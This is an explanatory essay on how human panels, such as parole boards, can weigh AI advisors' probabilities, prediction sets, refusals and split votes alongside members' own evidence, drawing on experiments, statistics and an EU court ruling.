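Voters' errors are independent if, among cases with the same true outcome, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates dependence with radiologists who each diagnose a patient from the same X-ray. A poor image can mislead them all. Likewise, if both members who favor release rely on the same treatment report, together they may deserve the weight of only one voter. In that case, with the AI at 55%, the chance that release is right drops from 75% to 56%.

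Poor calibration can reverse the result. If the two members say 70% but people who state that confidence are right only 55% of the time, their combined weight should be 0.40, less than the other side's 0.61.

Unequal priors are easier to miss. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 applicants reoffended, so before opening a man's file, anyone could give him a 60% chance of staying out of trouble. A member's 70% already includes that base rate, and the two members who said 70% had learned little about him beyond it. Multiplying the odds from all four opinions counts the base rate four times. To correct this, the panel has to divide each opinion's odds by the base-rate odds, multiply the results together, and then multiply by the base-rate odds once. With the AI at 55%, the man's chance of reoffending is then 53% instead of 25%, and the panel should refuse release.

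### A test with real groups

Meyen and colleagues tested the rule on seven groups of three students, without an AI. In each round, each student privately watched a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks. One simulated coin generated all three sequences, and it was equally likely to be fair or biased to produce red 60% of the time. Each student guessed whether the coin was fair or biased and stated a confidence from 50% to 100%. The group then talked, usually for less than two minutes, and gave a joint answer and confidence.

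The task met the rule's assumptions unusually well. The students saw different evidence, the two coins were equally likely, and earlier research had found that people's confidence in this task is well calibrated.

The groups chose the answer that the evidence favored in 76.2% of rounds. The researchers got the same rate when they applied confidence-weighted voting to the students' private answers, and 66.7% with a simple majority vote. In some rounds, one student had evidence that justified 76% confidence in an answer, while the other two had evidence that justified only 51% confidence in a different one. Confidence-weighted voting selects the first student's answer in these rounds, and groups often did something similar.

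Groups gave members more equal weight than the rule does and were less confident in the result. Where the rule gives 75% for the lone confident student, a group with this experiment's average tendencies would say about 61%. Such a group may choose correctly but underestimate the strength of its evidence, which matters if its cut-off isn't 50%.

Seven groups are too few for a precise comparison, and the groups' advantage over majority voting was statistically significant on one test but not on another. The students also had little to argue about, since they could only base their answers on an impression of the colors. The experiment shows that small groups can use confidence sensibly when they have little else to go on, but we don't know whether they would do the same with a number from an AI.

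### When the most confident member is right

Groups benefit from listening to confident members only if those members know more. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions in 211 teams. Members privately estimated quantities such as distances, historical dates and stock prices, and rated their confidence. They then talked and estimated again. The researchers checked whether the average estimate had become more accurate.

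Discussion helped some teams and hurt others. It was more likely to help when a team's more accurate members started out more confident than the less accurate ones. Silver and colleagues call this *collective calibration*. It depends only on how members compare with one another, unlike the calibration of an AI advisor. A team whose members all overstate their confidence can still score well if the most accurate member is also the most confident.

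Members were poor judges of whether talking had helped. Silver told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that teams became more confident about 90% of the time but more accurate only about 55% or 60% of the time. Unlike a parole panel, these members didn't have to agree on an answer. Having to agree might make the false confidence worse, although it might also force members to examine their differences.

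Discussion can make estimates much more accurate. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment in which 280 groups of five discussed each question for about a minute. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers. This is compatible with the findings of Silver and colleagues, because averaging several groups' answers can cancel out the mistakes of a group that followed the wrong person. A parole board can't average in this way because it has only one panel per prisoner.

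An AI that states 90% may be more confident than any member of the group. Whether that helps should depend on whether its confidence is high when the members are wrong. Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*. They gave medical multiple-choice questions to ten trios of medical students, to 30 students who were each paired with GPT-4 Turbo, and to pairs and trios of language models. Participants answered alone, discussed them by text and answered again.

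The researchers used the first answers and confidence levels to calculate how much the better partner could gain by adopting the other's answer whenever the other was more often right at that level of confidence. The possible gain was large for the student trios and the mixed pairs, and discussion made them more accurate. It was zero for pairs of leading 2025 models (Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). In these pairs, discussion raised the weaker model's accuracy from 72% to 78% but lowered the stronger one's from 80% to 78%.

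The four settings used different questions and rules, and the students in mixed pairs chose which questions to discuss, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it suggests that, before adding an AI to a panel, an organization could measure how often the AI is unsure of the same cases as the members or confidently wrong about them. If either is common, the AI's probabilities will contribute little.

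### Do two forecasts of 60% make 69%?

A panel can also use the odds calculation to combine two forecasts that agree. Suppose the prior is even and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 60%. Each forecast multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the combined odds are 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. If both forecasters used the same evidence in the same way, the combined probability stays at 60%. It is also 60% if the base rate is 60% instead of 50%, because neither forecaster has learned anything about the case that changes the odds.

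People usually average numerical probabilities. In eight experiments with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people were more likely to "count" verbal probabilities than numerical ones. When two advisors both said "likely", participants tended to think the event was very likely, but when both said 60%, participants tended to stay at about 60%. The difference appeared with both real and hypothetical events and also affected consumer decisions.

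Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) argue in *Combining verbal forecasts* that a phrase shifts people's beliefs in the direction it points, whatever probability it expresses. They asked 597 people in the UK and Ireland to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely a stock was to rise after one analyst's forecast, and again after a second analyst gave the same forecast.

| Both analysts' forecast | Rating after one | Rating after both |
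|---|---|---|
| "Rather likely" | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| "A chance" | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| "60–70% likely" | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| "30–40% likely" | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| "Not completely certain" | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 4.2 | 3.5 |

On average, participants said "a chance" meant 42% and "not completely certain" meant 52%. Yet repeating "a chance" raised ratings, while repeating "not completely certain" lowered them.

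Two numerical forecasts of 30–40% also raised people's likelihood ratings, although two independent forecasts of 35% should lower the probability to about 22% if the prior probability is 50%. Teigen and colleagues found that many people read "30–40% likely" as pointing to the possibility that the stock would rise. A parole panel that hears "a 35% chance of reoffending" from two sources might therefore become more worried when it should become less worried.

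In another experiment, the researchers tested forecasts that differed. People thought that an analyst who said "a chance" and one who said "rather likely" agreed more than they disagreed, but they thought the opposite about analysts who said 30–40% and 60–70%. This could matter more to a deliberating panel than the small shifts in ratings, because members are unlikely to argue about a disagreement they don't notice. Numbers would at least give them a reason to ask why the forecasts were so far apart.

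### Telling separate evidence from repetition

Neither averaging nor counting is always right. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, used a scenario about tennis doubles to test whether people can tell which one a case calls for. Two scouts forecast a team's chance of winning. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different player. Participants gave an estimate after the first scout's forecast and another after the second's.

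In the first study, 241 people saw pairs of identical forecasts. They moved an average of 0.38 points closer to certainty on a nine-point scale when the scouts had separate evidence, and 0.22 points when they had the same evidence. The format had a larger effect, with shifts averaging 0.45 points for words and 0.15 for numbers. Words did not make people any more or less sensitive to whether the evidence was separate. A second study, in which 238 people saw forecasts that differed slightly, also found larger shifts for separate evidence and for words.

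Earlier research mostly found that people ignore overlap between advisors' evidence. Strueder and Windschitl made the overlap very clear, which probably explains why their participants took it into account. A panel may therefore do better if somebody points out that two opinions come from the same file. But participants changed their estimates only slightly, and in the first study they left them unchanged more often than not.

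Numbers also make the calculation easier. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, participants in four experiments averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities more accurately with numbers than with words.

In all these experiments, individuals read forecasts from separate advisors. The results suggest a danger for panels that nobody seems to have tested directly. Suppose the AI labels a man "likely" to reoffend, meaning 62%, and each of the three panel members repeats the word only because the AI used it. The panel has heard "likely" four times but has only one piece of evidence, so the chance is still 62%. If the panel started from even odds and treated the four statements as independent, it would arrive at 88%. The shifts in the experiments were much smaller, so 88% is an extreme case, but repetition could still make a panel more confident than its evidence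 justifies.

Averaging protects a panel from this mistake, since the average of four statements of 62% is 62%. When members have separate evidence, though, averaging leaves them less certain than they should be. When all the members have just read the same AI estimate, counting that estimate more than once is probably the greater danger.

### False precision and anchoring

Teigen and colleagues note that numbers suggest objectivity and exactness, so an estimate can look more exact than the evidence behind it. Suppose one prisoner has an estimated 62% chance of reoffending and another 55%, each based on 100 comparable cases. A gap of seven points or more would appear about a third of the time even if the two comparison groups reoffended at the same rate. A panel that released only the second prisoner because of this gap might be responding to chance. Intervals would show the panel how uncertain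 the estimates are. Replacing the numbers with words would hide the false precision without making the estimates more reliable.

Numbers can also act as anchors, pulling later estimates toward them. In a 1970s experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel before asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. An AI's estimate deserves more influence than a number from a wheel, but that makes it harder for a group member to know how much to adjust her own estimate in response.

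The first number doesn't always dominate, however. When Teigen and colleagues gave people a forecast of 30–40% followed by one of 60–70%, their final ratings were higher than when the order was reversed. The researchers suspected that people saw a trend or felt obliged to revise their first rating.

An early AI estimate can mislead a group even if every member uses it correctly. Suppose that, starting from an even prior, each of the three members has separate evidence that puts the chance of reoffending at 45%. The AI, with evidence of its own, estimates 62%. A member who correctly combines the AI's figure with her own gets 57%. All three do this privately and arrive at the meeting in favor of refusing release. But pooling all four pieces of evidence would give 47%, which favors release. If the panel instead treated the three figures of 57% as independent, it would arrive at 70%, because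 it would have counted the AI's evidence three times.

To avoid this mistake, the panel needs to know what each member thought before seeing the AI's estimate. With numbers, the panel can then separate the members' evidence from the AI's, which would be impossible if three people had all said "likely".

### Models that are surer than they should be

The weighting rule gives too much weight to an AI that overstates its confidence. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied models that picked out puzzle pieces from a person's description. The raw probabilities that a model assigned to its own actions averaged 97%, but its choices were right 53% of the time. If a yes-or-no advisor were equally overconfident, a panel that accepted the 97% would give it a weight of 3.48, more than the combined weight of four members who are each right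 70% of the time. A weight based on its actual accuracy of 53% would be 0.12.

The reliability of a confidence figure depends partly on how it is produced. When the researchers instead asked the model to state how likely each piece was to be the right one, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 44 points to 15. That is a large improvement, but 15 points is still the difference between a 55% forecast and a 70% one. An organization that buys an AI advisor should therefore ask how the system produces its percentages and how closely they have matched results in similar cases.

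Poelitz and colleagues also asked 210 people to judge recorded moves individually. Participants who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the AI described the piece precisely and added a verbal hedge to moves the researchers knew were wrong, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were much less useful and could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty was a poor guide to which moves were wrong. Numerical advice poses the same problem for a panel, since an advisor that lowers its percentage when it is right leads members to doubt correct advice.

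People can learn to correct for a misleading number if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly saw an AI's stated confidence and predicted whether its answer was right. They improved with practice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. A parole panel, which gets slow and incomplete feedback, has few opportunities to learn this way.

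### A stated 95%

A very high probability might end a discussion before members have considered evidence that the AI lacked. The main evidence comes from studies of individuals. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images online with help from an AI that was right 81% of the time. At first, the clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis. In later stages they also saw the probability of each diagnosis, and in some of those stages they saw suspicious areas marked on the images.

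The researchers concluded that high confidence scores increased trust and led to over-reliance, but their figures support this only weakly. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower when diagnoses were shown with a score of 90% or more than when they were shown without a score. That difference was statistically significant, but the increase in trust was not. With scores below 90%, accuracy was 8.7 points lower than without a score, yet this larger difference was not significant. The stage without scores always came before the stages with them, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

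Low scores had a clearer effect on behavior. Clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer over their diagnoses. A panel might likewise spend more time on a case when the AI gives a score of 55%. That would be an advantage over a bare verdict, which doesn't show members which cases need the most effort.

Newer studies suggest that numbers often change how sure people feel without making them much more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy directly. Participants again worked alone, and the AI was right on 60% of the items.

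On visual puzzles, participants who saw the AI's answer with the probability of each option were right 60.5% of the time. In the other conditions, where participants saw the answer alone or with other kinds of support, accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences were not statistically significant. On logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, participants scored 47.0% with probabilities and 48.5% with the answer alone. The AI's written explanations helped much more on these questions.

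People who saw the AI's probabilities for the visual puzzles did not combine them with their own judgment as well as they could have. Cohen and colleagues took these participants' answers and replaced an answer with the AI's whenever the AI gave its top option a much higher probability than its second. This policy would have been right 69.5% of the time, though it may do less well on new puzzles because the researchers devised it after the experiment.

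None of these experiments included a group discussion, so they can't show that seeing "95%" makes a group stop talking sooner. A short discussion also isn't always a mistake. If the AI is calibrated, its 95% estimate is strong evidence that the person will reoffend, and documents as favorable as the employer's letter and treatment record lower the probability only to 86%. A panel should keep talking if it doubts the AI's calibration or may have much stronger evidence that wasn't available to the AI.

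### "Fifty-fifty" on bin Laden

In spring 2011 Barack Obama had to decide whether to send a team to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Officials' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, estimated about 60%, partly because he remembered how wrong the agency had been about weapons in Iraq. Obama found the numbers unhelpful and told his advisors that the odds were fifty-fifty. He later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

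In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser defend giving groups numbers, despite this case. They argue that a decision-maker can always condense a range of probabilities into a single one, which is clearer and loses nothing that matters to an immediate choice. How to condense it depends on the evidence behind each figure. Averaging 40% and 95% gives about 68%, while multiplying the odds from an even prior, as if the two estimates were independent, gives 93%. The officials were looking at much the same intelligence, so a figure near the average was easier to defend.

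Obama ordered the raid although he thought the chance was only 50%, so neither 68% nor 93% would have changed his decision. The spread mattered more to whether he should wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts should express confidence by saying how much new information might move their estimate. Waiting might have been worth the risk of a leak if another month of surveillance could have turned 60% into 20% or 90%, but there was little reason to wait if no obtainable information would have moved the estimate much.

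Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't prove 95% was the right estimate. The numbers showed that experts who had seen similar evidence disagreed widely, and Morell's reason for his lower figure was worth hearing. If every official had said "probably", Obama might have been less frustrated, but he would have had less reason to ask why they disagreed.

### When a probability counts as a decision

Designers of AI advisors can argue that a system which gives only a probability leaves the decision to people. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score, which was the probability that she would repay, based on her personal data. SCHUFA refused to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. It said that it only supplied information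 and that its customers made the decisions.

EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that had referred the case said lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that didn't know how the score worked.

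The ruling concerned lending. Its reasoning applies more readily to a hiring committee that receives a probability of success for each candidate than to parole decisions, which fall under a different EU directive with a similar restriction on automated decisions. Showing the committee "62%" instead of "reject" would not be enough to make the decision a human one, because that depends on how the committee uses the number.

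It is less clear what would count as drawing strongly on a score. The Court set no threshold, and frequent agreement with a score doesn't by itself show deference. A panel that checks its own evidence against a calibrated 95% and finds nothing nearly strong enough to outweigh it has good reason to give the score great weight. That panel hasn't deferred in the sense used here, but a court might still find that it drew strongly on the score.

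## Intervals, sets of answers and divided AI panels

A score alone doesn't show a panel how little the advisor may know about a case. Designers can show this with an *interval*, a *prediction set* or a *refusal*. An interval gives a range around the estimate, such as 54% to 70% around 62%. A prediction set lists the answers the advisor can't rule out, such as "nonviolent arrest or no arrest". A refusal states that the advisor can't answer and gives no estimate. When a question has only two possible answers, a set containing both is little different from a refusal.

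The best evidence on intervals mostly suggests that they make a group less critical. One might expect the opposite from intervals, sets of answers and divided AI panels, because all three leave members room to disagree.

### Why an interval persuades

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, so giving an interval could plausibly weaken advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested this in 12 online studies with 17,615 people, who each took part alone. In ten of the studies, participants predicted sports results, such as the total points in a football game. They then saw a prediction from a statistical model or a human advisor. In most studies, they chose whether to submit that prediction or their own, with a bonus for accuracy. Some participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance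 of a total between 30 and 60.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small. In the sports studies, participants chose the advisor's prediction about three percentage points more often when they saw an interval. When they predicted how 100 people had answered survey questions, they chose the advisor's prediction 35% of the time without an interval and 41% with one.

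Credibility explains part of this. Nobody can know the score of tomorrow's game, so an advisor who gives a range may seem to understand the task better than one who gives a single number. In the survey study, participants rated the same best guesses as more accurate when they came with intervals. These ratings statistically accounted for more than half of the effect, though the analysis was exploratory and can't establish the cause. A 95% interval was no more or less persuasive than a narrower 75% one, so people apparently cared that the advisor had considered uncertainty, but not much about how uncertain the advisor was.

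An interval can make even bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the advisor's guesses were random numbers, and participants' own predictions were better. They still chose the random guesses 35% of the time with an interval and 31% without one. In most of the other studies, the advice was better than the participants' predictions, so following it more often helped them.

An interval also shows people whether their own estimate is unusual. In eight of the 11 studies where Gaertig and Simmons could check this, seeing the interval significantly increased reliance on the advice among participants whose first prediction lay outside it. Among those inside it, the effect was usually small, and it reversed in a study about COVID-19 deaths. In that study, participants inside the interval moved 37% of the way toward the model's estimate, compared with 43% for similar participants who saw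 no interval. For participants outside it, seeing the interval raised the figure from 49% to 56%.

An interval may therefore invite disagreement from people who differ a little from the advisor, but not from people who differ a lot. On a panel, the member with the most to add may be one of those who differ a lot. Suppose the AI gives the man a 62% chance of reoffending, with an interval from 54% to 70%, and the psychologist, who has read his treatment record, puts it at 35%. Her estimate is far outside the interval but doesn't contradict it, because the interval describes the rate among men with similar criminal records, and the treatment record is a good reason to place this man below that rate. If she reads the interval as the range of reasonable opinions, she may give up a view she ought to defend. Gaertig and Simmons didn't test this, since their participants had no colleagues and no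 file that the advisor lacked.

### How to build a set of answers

An interval works for a quantity, but some panels have to choose among named outcomes or diagnoses. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's scores for each possible answer into a set of answers with a stated chance of containing the right one. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a general version that retrains the model with each possible answer filled in for the new case. A simpler version sets aside some past cases instead of retraining the model this way.

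Pennsylvania's parole board, whose software had many decision trees vote for one of three outcomes, could have used the simpler version. With invented numbers, the method would work like this:

1. Take 19 released prisoners whose outcomes are known and whose cases the software did not learn from.
2. For each one, look up the share of votes that went to what actually happened. A low share means that the software was badly wrong.
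3. Choose an acceptable error rate, say 10%. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18, and find the 18th highest of the 19 shares. Suppose it is 20%.
4. For a new prisoner, list every outcome that has at least 20% of the votes.

| | Violent arrest | Nonviolent arrest | No arrest | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 85% | 10% | 5% | Violent arrest |
| Second man | 55% | 35% | 10% | Violent or nonviolent arrest |
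| Third man | 40% | 35% | 25% | Any of the three |

The board's actual system would have printed "violent arrest" for all three men and "high" reliability for the first two forecasts.

The 90% comes from an argument about ranks. If the new man resembles the other 19, the vote share of his true outcome is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 shares. The set misses the true outcome only if that share is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The argument works even if the vote shares are poor estimates of probability, although a bad model produces longer sets.

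The guarantee requires that nothing systematically distinguish the new case from the old ones. Parole breaks this condition because a board learns the outcomes only of people it released. A set built from those cases carries no guarantee for applicants the board would normally have refused. Changes in policing or in the prison population could also break the condition.

### What 90% coverage leaves open

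The statistical guarantee behind a 95% prediction set applies to the method's results over many patients, and the method can do better for some kinds of patient than for others. This guarantee is easy to mistake for a probability about one patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a 95% set containing diseases B and D, and interprets it as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two, which the guarantee doesn't establish.

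Suppose a 90% method produces sets for 1,000 prisoners. Among the 800 with only property offenses, the set contains the true outcome for 760, or 95%. Among the 200 with violent offenses, it contains the true outcome for 140, or 70%. The overall rate is 900 out of 1,000, or 90% as intended, but a panel considering a man from the smaller group should have only 70% confidence in his set.

Shorter sets are also less reliable than the overall 90% figure if some sets list all three outcomes. A set that lists every outcome is always right but gives the panel no information. If 20 of every 100 prisoners receive one, 90% overall coverage means that the shorter sets contain the true outcome for 70 of the other 80, or 87.5%.

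Designers can try to even out such differences. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes tests on photographs of plants and animals, where many species are rare. With a modified method of scoring the answers, simulated users did better on the species they had identified worst and only slightly worse on those they had identified best.

A designer can also raise the coverage, but this makes the sets longer. A better model shortens them. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports tests of language models on eight subjects, including clinical knowledge and college medicine. Average error rates stayed within the chosen limit, and the stronger models needed fewer answers per set. A buyer can therefore compare two advisors by the length of their sets when both offer the same coverage under the same conditions.

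### Using a set

A set of answers is most useful to someone who can recognize the right one. The species study simulated two extreme users. One always picks the right answer if the set contains it, and the other picks from the set at random. Given sets of two answers that contain the right answer 90% of the time, the first user is right in 90% of cases and the second in 45%. A medical team that can order a test for each remaining diagnosis is close to the first user, but a parole panel isn't, because no test can show what a prisoner will do if released.

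*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites experiments by Straitouri, Cresswell, Zhang and their colleagues, published in 2023 and 2024, as evidence that sets of answers help human decision-makers. It also states that the practical effect of these methods still lags behind their progress.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for combining several experts' answers with a conformal set, but it assumes that the experts answer independently. Panel members no longer do so once they have talked to one another. To benefit from combining answers this way, a panel would have to collect them privately before the discussion.

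Like a categorical label, a set hides detail that a group member needs to weigh her own evidence. The set "violent or nonviolent arrest" could mean vote shares of 75% and 20%, or the reverse. A group might also stop considering the outcome that the set leaves out, even though a 90% method omits the true outcome one time in ten. Both risks are inferred from the format rather than from studies of real groups.

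### When the advisor should refuse

Refusals are useful only if a system refuses when it doesn't know the answer, and current language models differ enormously in how often they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

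In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But newer models don't always guess less. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

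These rates affect how much a panel can infer from receiving an answer. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 correctly and about five incorrectly, and declined the other 37. When it answered, it was right about 93% of the time. A model with as many right answers but a guessing rate of 50% would give 21 wrong answers, and would be right only 73% of the time when it answered.

The test covers facts that somebody could look up. A forecasting tool can almost always calculate some probability of reoffending, so its designers have to decide when it should give no advice. It could give none when there are too few comparable cases, when the prediction set contains every outcome, or, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggested, when the case is borderline.

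If the AI declined to answer, divided groups could not settle their disagreement by following it, as some did in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues. But the panel would also have no help in cases that may be the hardest, and cautious members might treat "don't know" as a warning and refuse release by default.

### Three AIs, or five

An organization can also put the same question to several AIs and show the panel all their answers. Disagreement among the AIs signals a doubtful case, even if none states a probability. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, March 2026) tested this with 348 people in Japan, who each decided alone.

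Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted to meet a speed-dating partner again. For each prediction, they gave their own answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases. Participants also saw a short explanation of each tree's answer, written by a language model.

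Three AIs helped more than one AI did on two of the questions. Average accuracy on income rose from 71% to 74%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy over one AI on any question.

Whether the AIs agreed made a larger difference to what people did with the advice. The results for reoffending were as follows.

| | Three AIs: 3–0 | Three AIs: 2–1 | Five AIs: 5–0 | Five AIs: 4–1 | Five AIs: 3–2 |
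|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI majority after first disagreeing with it | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Accepted the majority's answer when it was right | 54% | 31% | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Kept their own right answer when the majority was wrong | 42% | 75% | 58% | 50% | 84% |

Unanimity among three AIs led to over-reliance. Participants who had started with the right answer gave it up 58% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but only 25% of the time when one AI agreed with them. With five AIs, a single dissenter substantially reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the reduction on the income task was not significant.

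Less conformity didn't always improve decisions. When people predicted reoffending with advice from five AIs, one dissenter halved the share who accepted a correct majority and did not reliably help people keep their own correct answers. When participants initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was 67% if the AIs were unanimous and 37% if one dissented. Unanimous AIs tend to be right more often, so some of the conformity was sensible.

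After a 3–2 split, participants were no more accurate than before the advice, and their confidence fell on income and reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. Some participants did report confusion, including one who had seen only three AIs. But accuracy may have failed to improve simply because a 3–2 split is weak evidence. If the AIs are equally accurate and make independent errors, two votes on each side cancel out, and the panel of five gives no stronger evidence than one AI that is right 70% of the time.

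Participants' comments suggest both influences that Deutsch and Gerard described. One person thought that the majority "seemed more correct", while another "felt I had to go along". Of the 348 participants, 88 saw three AIs with human names, faces and a conversational tone, but these features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

If the AIs split 3–2, each side of a divided real panel would have some AIs to cite, which might keep a useful argument going. But the members might instead argue about which AIs to believe and stop discussing the prisoner. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because its participants didn't have to persuade anyone.

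### How often independent advisors will split

A panel of AI advisers can visibly disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (September 2026), Sasahara, Naito and Fujie calculated how often a user would see such a group divided.

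They count a split as visible when at least two advisors are on each side, so a lone dissenter doesn't qualify. Let *K* be the number of advisors, *p* the chance that each is right, and *q* the chance that each is wrong (1 − *p*). The probability of a visible split is

1 − *p*<sup>*K*−1</sup>(*p* + *Kq*) − *q*<sup>*K*−1</sup>(*q* + *Kp*).

The first subtraction removes the cases where all the advisors, or all but one, are right, and the second removes those where all, or all but one, are wrong. The table applies the formula to two levels of accuracy, with ties broken by a coin toss.

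| Number of advisors | 70% accurate: majority right | 70% accurate: visible split | 90% accurate: majority right | 90% accurate: visible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 44% | 99% | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 85% | 99.9% | 26% |
| 20 | 97% | 99% | Over 99.99% | 61% |

If twenty advisors are each 90% accurate, their majority would almost never be wrong, yet a panel would see them split in most cases. When each advisor is at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split, however many advisors there are. Below 80%, a split becomes more likely once there are enough advisors, which takes 14 at 70% accuracy and six at 60%. The two events overlap, since a divided group can still have a correct majority.

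A group should consider how an AI panel splits. Fourteen advisors with 70% accuracy produce a correct majority 94% of the time, but when they divide 8–6, the majority is right only 84% of the time. If both answers were equally likely at the outset, only the margin counts, so an 8–6 vote is as strong evidence as two advisors who agree. Trusting a narrow majority less is therefore reasonable and need not be under-reliance.

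### Why copies of one model don't count as a panel

All of these figures assume independent errors, which an organization doesn't get by running one model several times. The model's repeated answers to a single question can be independent, like rolls of a loaded die, but they all share the same bias. If the model misreads a man's file and usually gives the wrong answer, asking it more times makes a wrong majority more likely.

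In an extreme case, a model is right about 70% of prisoners and always repeats its answer when asked again. Five copies of it will always agree, and they will be right 70% of the time, the same as one copy. If five independent advisors with 70% accuracy all agreed, they would be right 98.6% of the time. A panel that mistook the copies for independent advisors would see unanimous agreement but have no more evidence than a single verdict provides.

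Different models are a better choice, but they may share training data and make the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues suggest using the split rate to check for this. If a group of AIs disagrees less often than the formula predicts, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, their errors are probably linked. An organization could run that check on past cases if it recorded each AI's vote before combining them.

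Sasahara and colleagues also propose comparing several ways to present the votes: showing every verdict, adding the margin and an estimated confidence, or giving one combined answer with the individual verdicts available. In each case, they advise keeping a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. Their work is purely theoretical, so it can't show which presentation would help a panel most.

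## Stated reasons: material for argument or a reason to agree

A panel that sees five AIs split 3–2 learns that a case is doubtful, but not why. Reasons can explain the doubt. Members of the parole panel can discuss each point on the advisor's list, such as the earlier burglaries or the lack of a job offer, but they can only accept, reject or adjust a number like 62%. Although reasons are meant to prompt discussion, they can also make a verdict more convincing without making it more likely to be right, and members may then stop discussing the case sooner.

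### What "reasons" can mean

A panel gets the most from a reason it can check against the case. Suppose the advisor lists "no job offer" and adds that an offer would halve the odds of reoffending. The chair has a letter from an employer offering the job, so she knows the advisor's information is out of date and can correct the estimate. Halving the odds from 1.63 to 0.82 lowers the probability from 62% to 45%. If the advisor had printed only "62%", she wouldn't have known whether that figure already included the job offer.

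An *attribution* shows which inputs affected the model's output and by how much. For a model that reads text, a program can produce one by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the output changes. An attribution describes the model, not the prisoner, so it can be accurate even when the estimate is bad. If a panel learns that the man's home district added eight points, it learns nothing new about him, but it may have a good reason to discount the estimate.

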